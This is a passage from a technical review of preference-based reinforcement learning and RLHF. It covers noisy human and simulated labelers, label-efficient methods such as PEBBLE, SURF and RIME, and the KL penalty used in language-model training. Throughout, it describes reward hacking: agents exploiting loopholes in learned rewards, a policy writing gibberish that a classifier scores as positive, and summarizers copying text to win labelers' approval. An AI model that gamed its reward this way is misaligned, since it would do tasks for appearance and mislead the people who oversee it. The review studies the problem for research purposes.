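Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens when people judge by regret but the program models them as adding up rewards. The learned reward for an action then approximates how far the action falls short of the best one, so it is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. If the learned reward were exact, training on it would quickly lead to the right policy, because the reward at each step would immediately indicate whether the action was a mistake.

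Small errors in the learned numbers can make an agent circle forever instead of finishing the task. This happens if the numbers around some loop add up to slightly more than zero and the agent doesn't discount later rewards. The researchers compared training a policy to accumulate the numbers as reward with taking the action that had the highest number, using 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the sign of the best loop's total predicted which approach did better. Another possible explanation of the reward pits is that the labelers were sensible and the error arose in fitting. The experiment used synthetic preferences and no Atari games, so it doesn't show that this happened in 2018.

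Designers can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training people to judge by summed reward or by regret made their choices follow that rule closely. Rewording the question helped only for some rules and settings. In a new task, people trained on one of the rules no longer followed it at all, which the researchers think may be due to fatigue.

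In their 2017 guide for the Atari tasks, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only the events in the clip. But they began the guide by telling contractors that they would be trying to teach an AI to play. According to studies that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, people often change their answers when they believe those answers will train a system. The guide may therefore have encouraged the shaping that later caused problems.

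### Slips and sincere disagreements

Some human labels are plain mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues put the mistake rate in their human experiments at 5% to 10%. To measure the harm, they added mistakes at several rates to the oracle's answers, in the same setup the human labelers had used. Mistake rates like the humans' had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

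The reward model's 10% allowance for random answers probably helped. Half of the random answers would be right by chance, so the allowance matches a mistake rate of 5%. The labelers' mistake rate of 10% was twice that.

Montezuma's Revenge is vulnerable to labeling mistakes because so few clips contain points. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 pairs differ in score, and a mistake on a tied pair means choosing one of the clips instead of marking a tie. If the labeler makes mistakes on 5% of pairs, they record about 48 correct preferences and 50 false ones. At 10%, they record 45 correct preferences and 100 false ones.

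Since this much noise did little harm in Breakout and Pong, random mistakes probably don't explain the poor human results there. The remaining explanation is the labelers' preference for ball hits, which biases the reward model in a consistent direction, so more labels only reinforce it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the experiment doesn't show how much harm came from mistakes and how much from punishing deaths. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers distinguished a human mistake from a sincere disagreement with the score, so the estimate of 5% to 10% may include both.

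### When the person is right

A human judgment that differs from the score counts as an error in these experiments only because the researchers chose the score as the goal. Human judgment can be the better guide. The contractors' instructions for Seaquest listed running out of air as very bad, and an animation published by OpenAI indicates that agents trained on human feedback learned to value oxygen. Yet the 2018 agents never learned to surface, even with human labels, so valuing oxygen was not enough.

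Some behaviours have no score for human judgments to differ from. In 2017 the researchers taught three of these, using the same settings as in their other experiments. The one-legged Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In Enduro, after about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, a car learned to stay almost exactly even with other cars, instead of passing them, for a substantial part of the episode, although changes in the background confused it.

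A car that never passes anyone is a failure by the game's own score. Similarly, DeepMind describes the endless rallies in Pong as the agent hacking its reward function, but they would be a success if somebody had asked for long rallies.

The evidence for the three behaviours consists of videos and short descriptions. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so nobody had to interpret another person's goal, and they also judged the result. Without a true reward, they had no direct test for exploitation. Watching longer videos is a reasonable check for a backflip, where failure is obvious. Keeping level with traffic is harder to check, partly because the goal was loose. Under the written guide for that task, having no other cars around is also fine, so a car that found an empty stretch of road and stayed there would have met the description.

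## How few labels can the loop run on, and what if the teacher errs?

A frozen reward model needs labels only once, but online updating needs a person available for as long as the policy trains, because a labeler can judge only behaviour the policy has already produced. The 2017 Atari runs used 5,500 human answers per game, and Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that people who judge clips for that long get tired and make more mistakes. Labelers also spend time waiting. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, had students answer 100 questions each while a policy trained. Answering took about five minutes, but each student had to set aside about 20, mostly to wait for the next clips.

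Much of the later research on preference-based control therefore tried to use fewer labels. But having fewer labels makes exploits harder to fix, since a loophole stays open until someone judges a clip that shows it.

### Exploring before asking

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) gives two reasons why the 2017 method needed so much human labeling. An untrained policy moves at random, so the labeler has little to judge in its clips and the reward model learns little from the first answers. The method's learning algorithms also discarded experience soon after using it, so the policy needed many steps to improve and the labeler had to supervise a longer run.

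Their method, PEBBLE, starts without any labels. For 10,000 steps the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike the ones it has already seen:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here sᵏ is the k-th nearest neighbour of the state s among all the states in the agent's memory. The reward is −4.6 if that neighbour is at a distance of 0.01, and 0 if it is at a distance of 1. A robot that lies still keeps returning to the same states and gets little reward, so the policy learns to move in varied ways. This spreads its visits more evenly over the possible states, which raises their entropy. The first clips the labeler sees then show a range of movements.

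After that, labeling and training alternate. In each session, the program looks for pairs of clips on which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50–50, collects the teacher's answers and refits an ensemble of three networks. Each network's output stays between −1 and 1, which limits how much the model can overrate a single step.

The policy trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which means it learns from a large store of past steps, including those taken by earlier versions of the policy. Refitting the reward model makes the stored rewards out of date, so the program relabels all of them each time, much as Ibarz and colleagues did in 2018.

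Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with the 2017 method, which they rebuilt with a newer policy-gradient algorithm, PPO. They used a synthetic oracle and three simulated walking and running tasks. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. The rebuilt method fell short of PPO trained on the true reward with either 1,400 or 2,100 labels. Adding the exploration phase improved the rebuilt method on two of the three tasks. In PEBBLE, relabeling accounted for a large gain on Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, and exploration added more.

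The 2017 labelers needed three to five seconds per answer, so 1,400 labels would take between 70 minutes and two hours. The 2017 robots also needed only 700 to 1,400 labels, though on different tasks, so the evidence of a saving comes from the side-by-side comparison, not the number of labels. Robot arms needed far more, with budgets of up to 10,000 labels for tasks such as opening a window and up to 50,000 for sweeping a ball into a hole or opening a drawer. At the same pace, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to give 50,000 answers.

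The reward model stops updating once the label budget runs out, and any later training uses the frozen model. On the two-legged Walker and Cheetah, PEBBLE collected up to 140 labels every 20,000 steps, so a budget of 1,400 ran out after about 200,000 steps. Since its average return matched SAC's, no exploit can have done much damage in those runs. The learning curves show only the true return, so a reader can't tell whether the learned reward had begun to drift from it.

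### Walking on one leg

Lee and colleagues also tested whether human labels could avoid an exploit. The Walker's handwritten reward gives the maximum score to a robot that walks on only one leg, and an agent trained on that reward learned to walk that way. An agent trained on 200 human comparisons instead learned to walk on both legs.

In this test, the flawed reward was the handwritten one, which left out something that people noticed. The test doesn't show whether a policy could exploit the reward model trained on those 200 answers. The researchers did the labeling, and the evidence is a set of video frames.

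The same people taught three behaviours that have no standard score. A cart learned to swing a pole after 50 comparisons, the four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg after 200, and the one-legged Hopper learned a backflip after 50. OpenAI's 2017 backflip took about 900 comparisons.

### Teachers with programmed flaws

An oracle never errs, so scores under an oracle say little about how a method copes with people. *B-Pref* replaces it with simulated teachers that have one flaw each. When a teacher receives two clips, A and B, it goes through four steps:

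1. If both clips earn less true reward than a threshold, the teacher skips the pair.
2. If their totals differ by less than another threshold, it answers "equal".
3. Otherwise it prefers A with the probability below.
4. With probability ε, it then reverses its answer.

$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r^A_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r^A_t\right)+\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r^B_t\right)}$$

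H is the number of steps in a clip, and r is the true reward. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. The teacher chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches an oracle, which always picks the better clip, as β grows without limit. The teacher called Stoc uses β = 1, which gives the plain Bradley–Terry rule, so its error rate depends on the scale of the task's rewards.

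The factor γ makes a teacher short-sighted. The Myopic teacher uses γ = 0.9, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight and the first step carries almost none.

The thresholds for skipping and for "equal" rise as the policy improves, because each is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If the policy earns 800 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 40 on average and the threshold is 4. An answer of "equal" then means that the two clips' total rewards are within 4 points of each other.

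The benchmark's scores appear only in plots, but Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE with most of the same teachers and published their scores as numbers. The table gives the true return for Walker and Quadruped and the success rate for two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and hammering.

| Teacher | Flaw | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
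| Equal | calls close pairs equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | skips pairs of poor clips | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | favours the end of a clip | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake | reverses 30% of answers | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Reversed answers did by far the most harm, even though the runs with a 30% mistake rate had two to four times as many labels as those with rates below 20%. The damage was moderate at the benchmark's own rate of 10%, where PEBBLE scored 749 on Walker and 93% on Button Press. On Walker, short-sightedness did about as much damage. The Hammer scores varied so much between runs that the differences among the first four teachers mean little.

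*B-Pref* likewise found the worst results with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On harder tasks such as Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the oracle, possibly because an oracle forces the reward model to rank nearly identical clips, while an "equal" label also gives some information about how much the clips differ.

The benchmark's designers tried to reduce the effect of wrong answers by training on targets of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but it hardly helped. They credit the idea to the Atari papers, but Ibarz and colleagues describe adjusting the reward model's prediction instead of the targets. When an answer contradicts a predicted reward gap of 3 between two clips, the Atari adjustment roughly halves the correction, while softened targets reduce it by only about 5%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the Atari version.

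In the benchmark, choosing uncertain pairs helped on Quadruped, but also choosing clips to cover varied behaviour brought no further gain. Lee and colleagues saw no gain from uncertain pairs on Walker, Cheetah or the easiest arm tasks. The choice of questions therefore seems to matter mainly on hard tasks.

The designers also plotted the learned and true rewards at each step as trained PEBBLE policies ran, and the two were reasonably well aligned. This is a direct but small check for exploitation, and it covered only runs with the oracle, so it doesn't show how a policy behaves when its reward model is trained on wrong answers. When Tien and colleagues used similarly flawed teachers on fixed data, the policies were much worse even though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high.

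### Stretching each label

One way to save labels is to train the reward model on some of its own predictions. For each labeled pair of clips, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) draws four unlabeled pairs from the agent's memory. If the reward model gives one clip in a pair a probability above 0.99 (0.999 in some tasks) of being preferred, SURF uses that prediction as a label. SURF also trims each labeled clip at random, for example to between 45 and 55 of its 60 steps, and keeps the label, on the assumption that a person would still prefer the same clip. In one robot-arm task with a few hundred questions, SURF reached a success rate of about 100%, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE.

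The scripted teacher in those tests made no mistakes, and the researchers measured true return and success rate. SURF could make an exploit worse. If the reward model wrongly scores a clip that uses a loophole more than 4.6 above another clip, which corresponds to a preference probability above 0.99, SURF creates a label that prefers the loophole and trains on it alongside any human answers to the contrary.

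Cao and colleagues had earlier trained a separate program to predict the labeler's answers from previous ones, which cut the number of labels by up to 30%. They also replaced "left" and "right" with a grade for how strongly the labeler prefers a clip. But their simulated labeler computes the grade from the better clip's reward alone, so a clip with a reward of 90 gets the same grade against one with 89 as against one with 0. The grade therefore still doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other.

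RUNE, from *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds a bonus to the learned reward where the reward networks disagree. The bonus has a small weight that shrinks over time. Early in training, it steers the policy towards behaviour that the networks still disagree about, which gives the labeler a chance to judge that behaviour before the policy depends on it. Like uncertainty sampling, RUNE doesn't single out a loophole that all the networks overrate.

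*UBP2* (2026) uses uncertainty more widely. It plans ahead with ensembles of networks that predict the reward, the environment's response and future returns, and it requests labels for pairs with both high predicted reward and high disagreement. Those pairs would include exploits on which the networks disagree. In the reported experiments, the agent succeeded earlier than the alternatives on most tasks, but this result does not measure exploitation.

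Cheng and colleagues compared these methods, including their own, RIME, using a teacher that reversed some answers at random. The table gives each method's average result over five mistake rates, measured as success rates for the three arm tasks.

| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50% | 19% | 26% |
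| SURF | 211 | 341 | 126 | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| RUNE | 584 | 424 | 153 | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| RIME | 838 | 602 | 416 | 86% | 52% | 42% |

SURF and RUNE, which extend PEBBLE to need fewer labels, did worse than PEBBLE in all six tasks. When there are few labels, each wrong one has more influence on the reward model.

### When a correct answer looks like a mistake

RIME tries to find wrong labels and discard or correct them. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that strongly contradicts the reward model is probably wrong. RIME measures the contradiction as −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the labeler's answer. It keeps labels for which this value is below a threshold and ignores most of the others. If the value exceeds 6.9, meaning P is below about one in a thousand, it reverses the label and trains on the reversed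 version.

The lower threshold changes during training:

$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels the program trusted in the previous update, α is a constant of 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of −ln P over the data. The weight βₜ falls from 3 to 1, so the program accepts less probable labels early on, when the policy's behaviour is changing quickly. On Walker the threshold settled at about 0.97, so the program kept a label only if the model gave it a probability of at least 38%.

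RIME's filter relies on its own reward model, so that model needs to be reasonable from the start. RIME trains it during the exploration phase to predict the exploration reward. This also avoids a problem in PEBBLE, whose performance drops when labeling begins because it discards what its value network has learned.

When 30% of the teacher's answers were reversed, RIME scored 741 on Walker and 80% on Button Press, while PEBBLE scored 431 and 22%. RIME still needed more labels as mistakes increased. With 30% mistakes, halving the labels reduced its scores to 493 on Walker and 39% on Button Press. It failed on Cheetah at 40% mistakes and on Walker at 45%, even with ten times as many labels.

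These experiments all measure the true return or success rate under online updating, but none includes a policy that has found a loophole, where the filter could do harm. A correct answer against a loophole contradicts the reward model just as a careless mistake does. Suppose the model scores a loophole clip 3 higher than a better clip, and the labeler correctly prefers the better one. The model gives that answer a probability of 0.047, so −ln P is 3.05 and a threshold of 0.97 excludes it. If the gap is 7, −ln P is just over 6.9, and the program reverses the label, recording that the labeler preferred the loophole.

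The program reassesses the labels at every update, so an excluded label can be used again once other labels have lowered the loophole's reward. Labels on several clips that each show a milder version of the exploit might lower it enough, but such clips become rare if the policy has already settled on the full exploit.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) learns a compact representation of the clips that labelers preferred and rewards behaviour for resembling it. Its rewards correlated better with the true reward than those of earlier methods across several rates of labeling mistakes. This correlation is closer to a test for exploitation than a final score is, but the experiments used fixed recordings, where a policy has less room to discover new behaviour. Huang and colleagues (2025) train three reward networks that pick out trustworthy labels for one another.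 Their method copes with up to 40% random mistakes but also needs demonstrations.

### Errors that follow the clips

Random reversals are as likely on an obvious pair as on a difficult one, which is unlike how people err. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers whose mistakes depend on the clips. Some confuse similar clips, some err when the robot's joint forces differ greatly between the clips, and some err on the pairs the reward model is least certain about. They tested RIME with these teachers and with teachers that err at random at the same rates.

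On Cheetah with 40% mistakes, RIME's return was 309 when the mistakes were random, 2 when they fell on pairs the model was uncertain about, and practically 0 when they fell on pairs that were both uncertain and similar. But on Walker with 10% mistakes, RIME's return was higher when the mistakes fell on uncertain pairs (918) than when they were random (848). In 94% of the conditions on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, RIME was not the best of the four methods, even though it filters wrong answers and PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE do not. SURF was often the worst, probably because it copies wrong answers into its own labels.

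Li and colleagues also let vision-language models answer the questions. In a task where a cart balances a pole, a small model disagreed with the true reward on 46% of pairs, close to guessing, yet the policy reached a return of −201. Random mistakes at the same rate produced −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, so they did little harm. With a larger model and a mistake rate of 7%, random mistakes gave the better return (−22, against −158 for the model), though that result comes from one run. The mistake rate alone therefore doesn't predict how well the policy will do.

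### What the flaws say about people

Cheng and colleagues collected answers from five students in unrelated subjects who knew only that the one-legged Hopper should do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a handwritten backflip reward. RIME still learned repeated backflips from 100 answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE trained on answers from the same students. PEBBLE's designers, who knew the method, had needed only 50 answers.

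The 40% figure may overstate how often the students erred. The handwritten reward is the 2017 backflip formula, which had produced less elegant flips than human comparisons did. When a student disagreed with the formula, the student may have been right. In the Atari experiments, where the score was the goal by definition, Ibarz and colleagues estimated that humans made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time.

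*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports higher error rates for human labels on recordings of a simulated hand turning a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. The researchers call these labels exceptionally noisy and compare them with a walking task in which labels were reversed at random. In that task, every preference-based method got worse as the reversal rate approached 50%.

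But people who guessed would contradict the reward only half the time. Unless the dataset is small, a rate of 60% suggests that the labelers consistently preferred something the reward penalizes. RIME's filter doesn't help in that case, because if most answers favour one kind of behaviour, the reward model learns that pattern first, and the answers that agree with the true reward look like mistakes.

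## Why did language-model training turn to a penalty for leaving the pretrained model?

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI moved the comparison method from games and robots to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They applied it to GPT-2, a language model, which is a network that predicts how a text continues. They kept the reward model and the human labelers, and added a penalty for moving the policy away from the network it started as. This KL penalty, or a close variant, became the usual protection against reward model exploitation in language models.

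Developers may have adopted the penalty partly as a substitute for online updating. People read slowly, so developers froze the reward model during a training run and used the penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text that the labels covered. Over a whole project, though, they went on collecting labels on their newest policies. In one large project, they did so with a penalty so weak that they doubted it was needed.

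### A price on unlikely words

A language model takes in the text so far and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. For reinforcement learning, they make two copies. One copy becomes the policy, and the other stays fixed as the reference. The policy writes a reply y to a prompt x, the reward model scores the reply, and the policy trains on

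$$R(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes this reply, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference writes it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference to write the reply, the penalty is β × 0.69. If the policy is less likely to write it, the penalty becomes a small bonus. The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the policy's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference agree and positive otherwise. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the penalty is a sum over tokens.

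When the reward is known, the policy with the best penalised score multiplies the reference's probability for each reply by exp(r̂/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In an example with invented numbers, the text so far is "The soup was", only four next words are possible, and the reward model wrongly gives its highest reward to "joy".

| Next word | Learned reward | Reference | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
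|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 60% | 58% | 32% | 2% |
| fine | 0 | 30% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| superb | 2 | 9% | 24% | 36% | 14% |
| joy | 3 | 1% | 7% | 29% | 84% |

With β = 1, "good" has a weight of 0.60 × e¹ = 1.63 and "joy" has 0.01 × e³ = 0.20, so the reward model's mistake does little damage. Without a penalty, the policy would always write "joy". The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting the error but doesn't correct the reward model. It also holds back "superb" in the same way, although people may really prefer that word.

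The strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues scaled theirs to a standard deviation of 1 over text from the reference model and used β = 0.1 for news summaries. By the formula, one extra standard deviation of learned reward should then make a reply e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to others. Trained policies don't get that far. In a test with a known reward, the policy was still well short of the best possible one after two million samples, so both the penalty and the length of training limited it.

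In other runs, the researchers chose a target KL divergence and let a program adjust β by up to 2% at a time to reach it. For cheerful story continuations, the target was 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) over 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. This corresponds to making each chosen token about one and a half times as likely as under the pretrained model.

### From melodies to GPT-2

The 2017 robot experiments used TRPO, which keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Over many updates, the policy can still move far from where it started. The penalty in language models instead measures the distance from the pretrained model, which stays fixed.

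The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximises reward minus its divergence from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used it in *Sequence Tutor* to improve melodies. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, but its tunes wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to excessive repetitions. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it on handwritten rules of music theory, with a penalty for diverging from the original network. Repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A copy trained on the rules alone chose notes with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, which is what random choice among the 38 options would give.

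The researchers knew that the rules described only part of what makes a good melody, and they relied on the reference for the rest. But a reference can't rule out bad behaviour to which it assigns high probability. In their second experiment, a network wrote the chemical formulas of possible drugs. It could exploit the reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule N or by writing long chains of carbon atoms, so the researchers added hand-written penalties to stop both. The final policy still tended to write simple molecules rich in carbon, and its average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Carbon was already a likely symbol under the reference, so the KL penalty hardly discouraged it.

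A second paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), used the penalty because it trained chatbots on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots, with no new data arriving. The reward came from handwritten measures, such as the sentiment and length of the person's reply, how often the person typed "ha", and whether the chatbot had asked a question.

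The algorithm estimates the future reward of every next word and builds its training targets from the highest estimate. Estimates for words that are rare in the data are noisy, so the highest one is often too high. An agent that learns from fixed data cannot try the word and correct the estimate, as an exploring agent would. A policy trained on a frozen reward model has the same problem, because the reward model is not corrected when it overrates a behaviour.

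Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote plausible and unusually cheerful sentences. People rated each chatbot from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The version without a penalty averaged a total of 11.9 points, and the best version with one averaged 14.7. The penalty prevented a collapse more than it improved conversation, since the ratings showed no gain over the pretrained chatbot.

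Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from these two papers and gave three reasons for it. It keeps the policy's output varied, it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and in the story tasks it is part of the goal, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. When they trained a policy without the penalty, using a classifier trained on product reviews as the reward, it wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave these samples a 99.97% probability of being positive. With only a bonus for varied output, the text was still gibberish, so the part of the penalty that mattered was the probability the pretrained model gave to the words.

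This demonstration doesn't compare the penalty with online updating. The reward was a fixed program, and no person saw the gibberish during training. A labeler would probably have rejected it at a glance.

### What fresh labels added to the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline labels on four tasks. Two were story continuations, one judged for positive feeling and one for vivid description, and two were summaries, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles. In the offline runs, all the labels covered text by the original GPT-2. In the online runs, people also labeled text by the current policy, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times during training. As in the Atari games, labels came fastest at the beginning, and half of those collected during training arrived in the first 29% of the run.

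The company that supplied the training labels also supplied the people who compared the finished policies. The researchers call this risky because a policy may have learned to exploit quirks of the labeling.

| Task | Labels per policy | Comparisons won by the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vivid continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
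| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

(The introduction gives 71% for Reddit summaries.) All the policies in the table trained with the KL penalty, so the comparison shows what fresh labels add to it. Fresh labels made no noticeable difference in the story tasks and helped moderately with the summaries, where the offline policy often made inaccurate statements. The researchers suggest that learning a style needs very little data, since a pretrained model can learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples.

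The advantage in summaries is uncertain because each policy comes from a single run. In the same experiment, a policy trained on 60,000 Reddit labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000, which shows how noisy the results were. The researchers warn that the gap between online and offline on an automatic measure of summary quality could be mostly noise.

### What the labelers rewarded

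Labelers preferred the summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which worried the researchers. The policies mostly copied. Sentences taken whole from the source made up 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% of those in the news summaries. A program that returns the first three sentences of the text beat the trained policy in 55% of Reddit comparisons and 60% of news comparisons.

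The instructions told labelers to penalise false statements but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 texts per task and found that the copied summaries were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, while the original GPT-2's were accurate for 6 of each. But accuracy doesn't fully explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect that some labelers just checked for copying, because this is much quicker than checking facts.

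Online updating couldn't correct the copying, because labelers who favoured it rewarded it again with every new label. The KL penalty couldn't prevent it either, because copying is not unusual for a language model. Before this training, GPT-2 began 10% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, and the trained policy did so 78% of the time.

The starting model mattered because it determined which habits incurred little penalty. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on human-written summaries before applying the same reinforcement learning, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% for Reddit and 30% for news. These policies paraphrased, often wrongly, and labelers liked them less.

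### Batches in place of a continuous loop

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their best summaries had required online labels, but they planned to give up the continuous loop, partly because of the software. Labeling, reward model training and policy training ran at the same time, and a bug in any of them stopped all three. It was also hard to debug one part while the others kept changing, so they often had to switch to offline runs to find a fault.

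The third reason was the poor quality of the labels. The system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting at any time, and the labeling company, Scale AI, had to return answers quickly. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, some of that worker's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. When picking the best of four texts, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time and a researcher and a labeler only about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

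They proposed working in batches. The developers collect labels on the pretrained model's text, fit the reward model, freeze it and train a policy. They then collect labels on that policy's text and repeat. Within each round, only the KL penalty and the length of training keep the policy from exploiting the reward model. Between rounds, people see what the policy has learned to do.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for Reddit summaries, with larger models in the style of GPT-3. They call their method "offline", although they alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining on all the data so far. Between batches, they supervised the labelers. New labelers practised on examples with the researchers' answers, and all labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room. They also had to write down what a summary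 seemed to mean before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguous summaries. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare answers.

When choosing between two summaries, labelers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for a choice of four, but the gap between labelers and researchers had closed. The labeling took thousands of hours. Even at the minimum of 2,000 hours for about 65,000 comparisons, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, compared with three to five seconds for an Atari clip.

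The KL penalty remained important in this project, which set β = 0.05 and used a reference model already trained on human-written summaries. As the researchers weakened the penalty, the summaries first improved and then became worse, while the learned reward kept rising.

### Weekly rounds with almost no penalty

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that the penalty replaced fresh labels. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, trained chat assistants with up to 52 billion weights and used a penalty coefficient of 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted at most about 0.1 points from a policy's learned reward. By their formula, a difference of 0.1 points means that people prefer one reply to another 52.5%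 of the time instead of 50%. They write that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Instead, they collected new labels from crowdworkers, who for about five weeks chatted with the newest policies and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly once a week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, fitted new reward models and trained new policies. These rounds produced 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness.

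Few of the early comparisons contained very good replies, so the reward model was least reliable at the high scores that policies were trained to reach. To measure this, researchers split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy on one model while scoring it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other one. This test may understate the problem, because two models fitted to similar data can share mistakes.

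To check whether fresh labels helped, they trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from the first model they had deployed. The second policy's were split equally among comparisons from that model, comparisons of replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Because its comparisons included both the selected replies and the weekly rounds, the experiment can't separate their effects. Even with the weekly rounds, the reward model's predictions failed to match the crowdworkers' ratings as the policies trained.

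Each round was a form of relearning, since the researchers trained a new policy on a fixed reward model instead of continuing to train the old policy. New Atari agents trained this way had failed badly in three of nine games. The assistants had the advantage of starting as capable language models instead of making random moves, and their data still included comparisons of the text that such models write at the start of training.

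The table sets the four projects side by side. The coefficients aren't comparable across rows, because the projects scaled their rewards differently.

| Project | Fixed reference | Penalty | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, chatbots | pretrained chatbot | essential to good results | none |
| Ziegler and colleagues, online summaries | GPT-2 | β = 0.03 or 0.1 | throughout training |
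| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | model trained on human summaries | β = 0.05 | large batches |
| Bai and colleagues, assistants | prompted-style chat model | β = 0.001 | roughly weekly rounds |

Not everyone could afford repeated rounds of human labelling, which the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes as effective but expensive and slow. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that most open-source projects still trained on a fixed set of comparisons. In its own recipe, the policy produces new text in each round, and a preference model trained on public data sets scores it in place of people. This gives the policy feedback on its latest behaviour, but only new human labels could correct the preference model's own mistakes.

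### Why the penalty suited text

The 2017 agents began by moving at random, so they had no reference worth staying close to. If the reference chooses among n actions with equal probability, the KL divergence is log n minus the entropy of the policy. Penalizing it only adds a bonus for randomness, which the robot runs already had. The 2018 Atari agents started by imitating an expert, which gave them a usable reference. But they went on to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and a strong penalty might have prevented some of that improvement. The penalty that Tien and colleagues tried on robots kept the policy close to recordings that included completely random behaviour.

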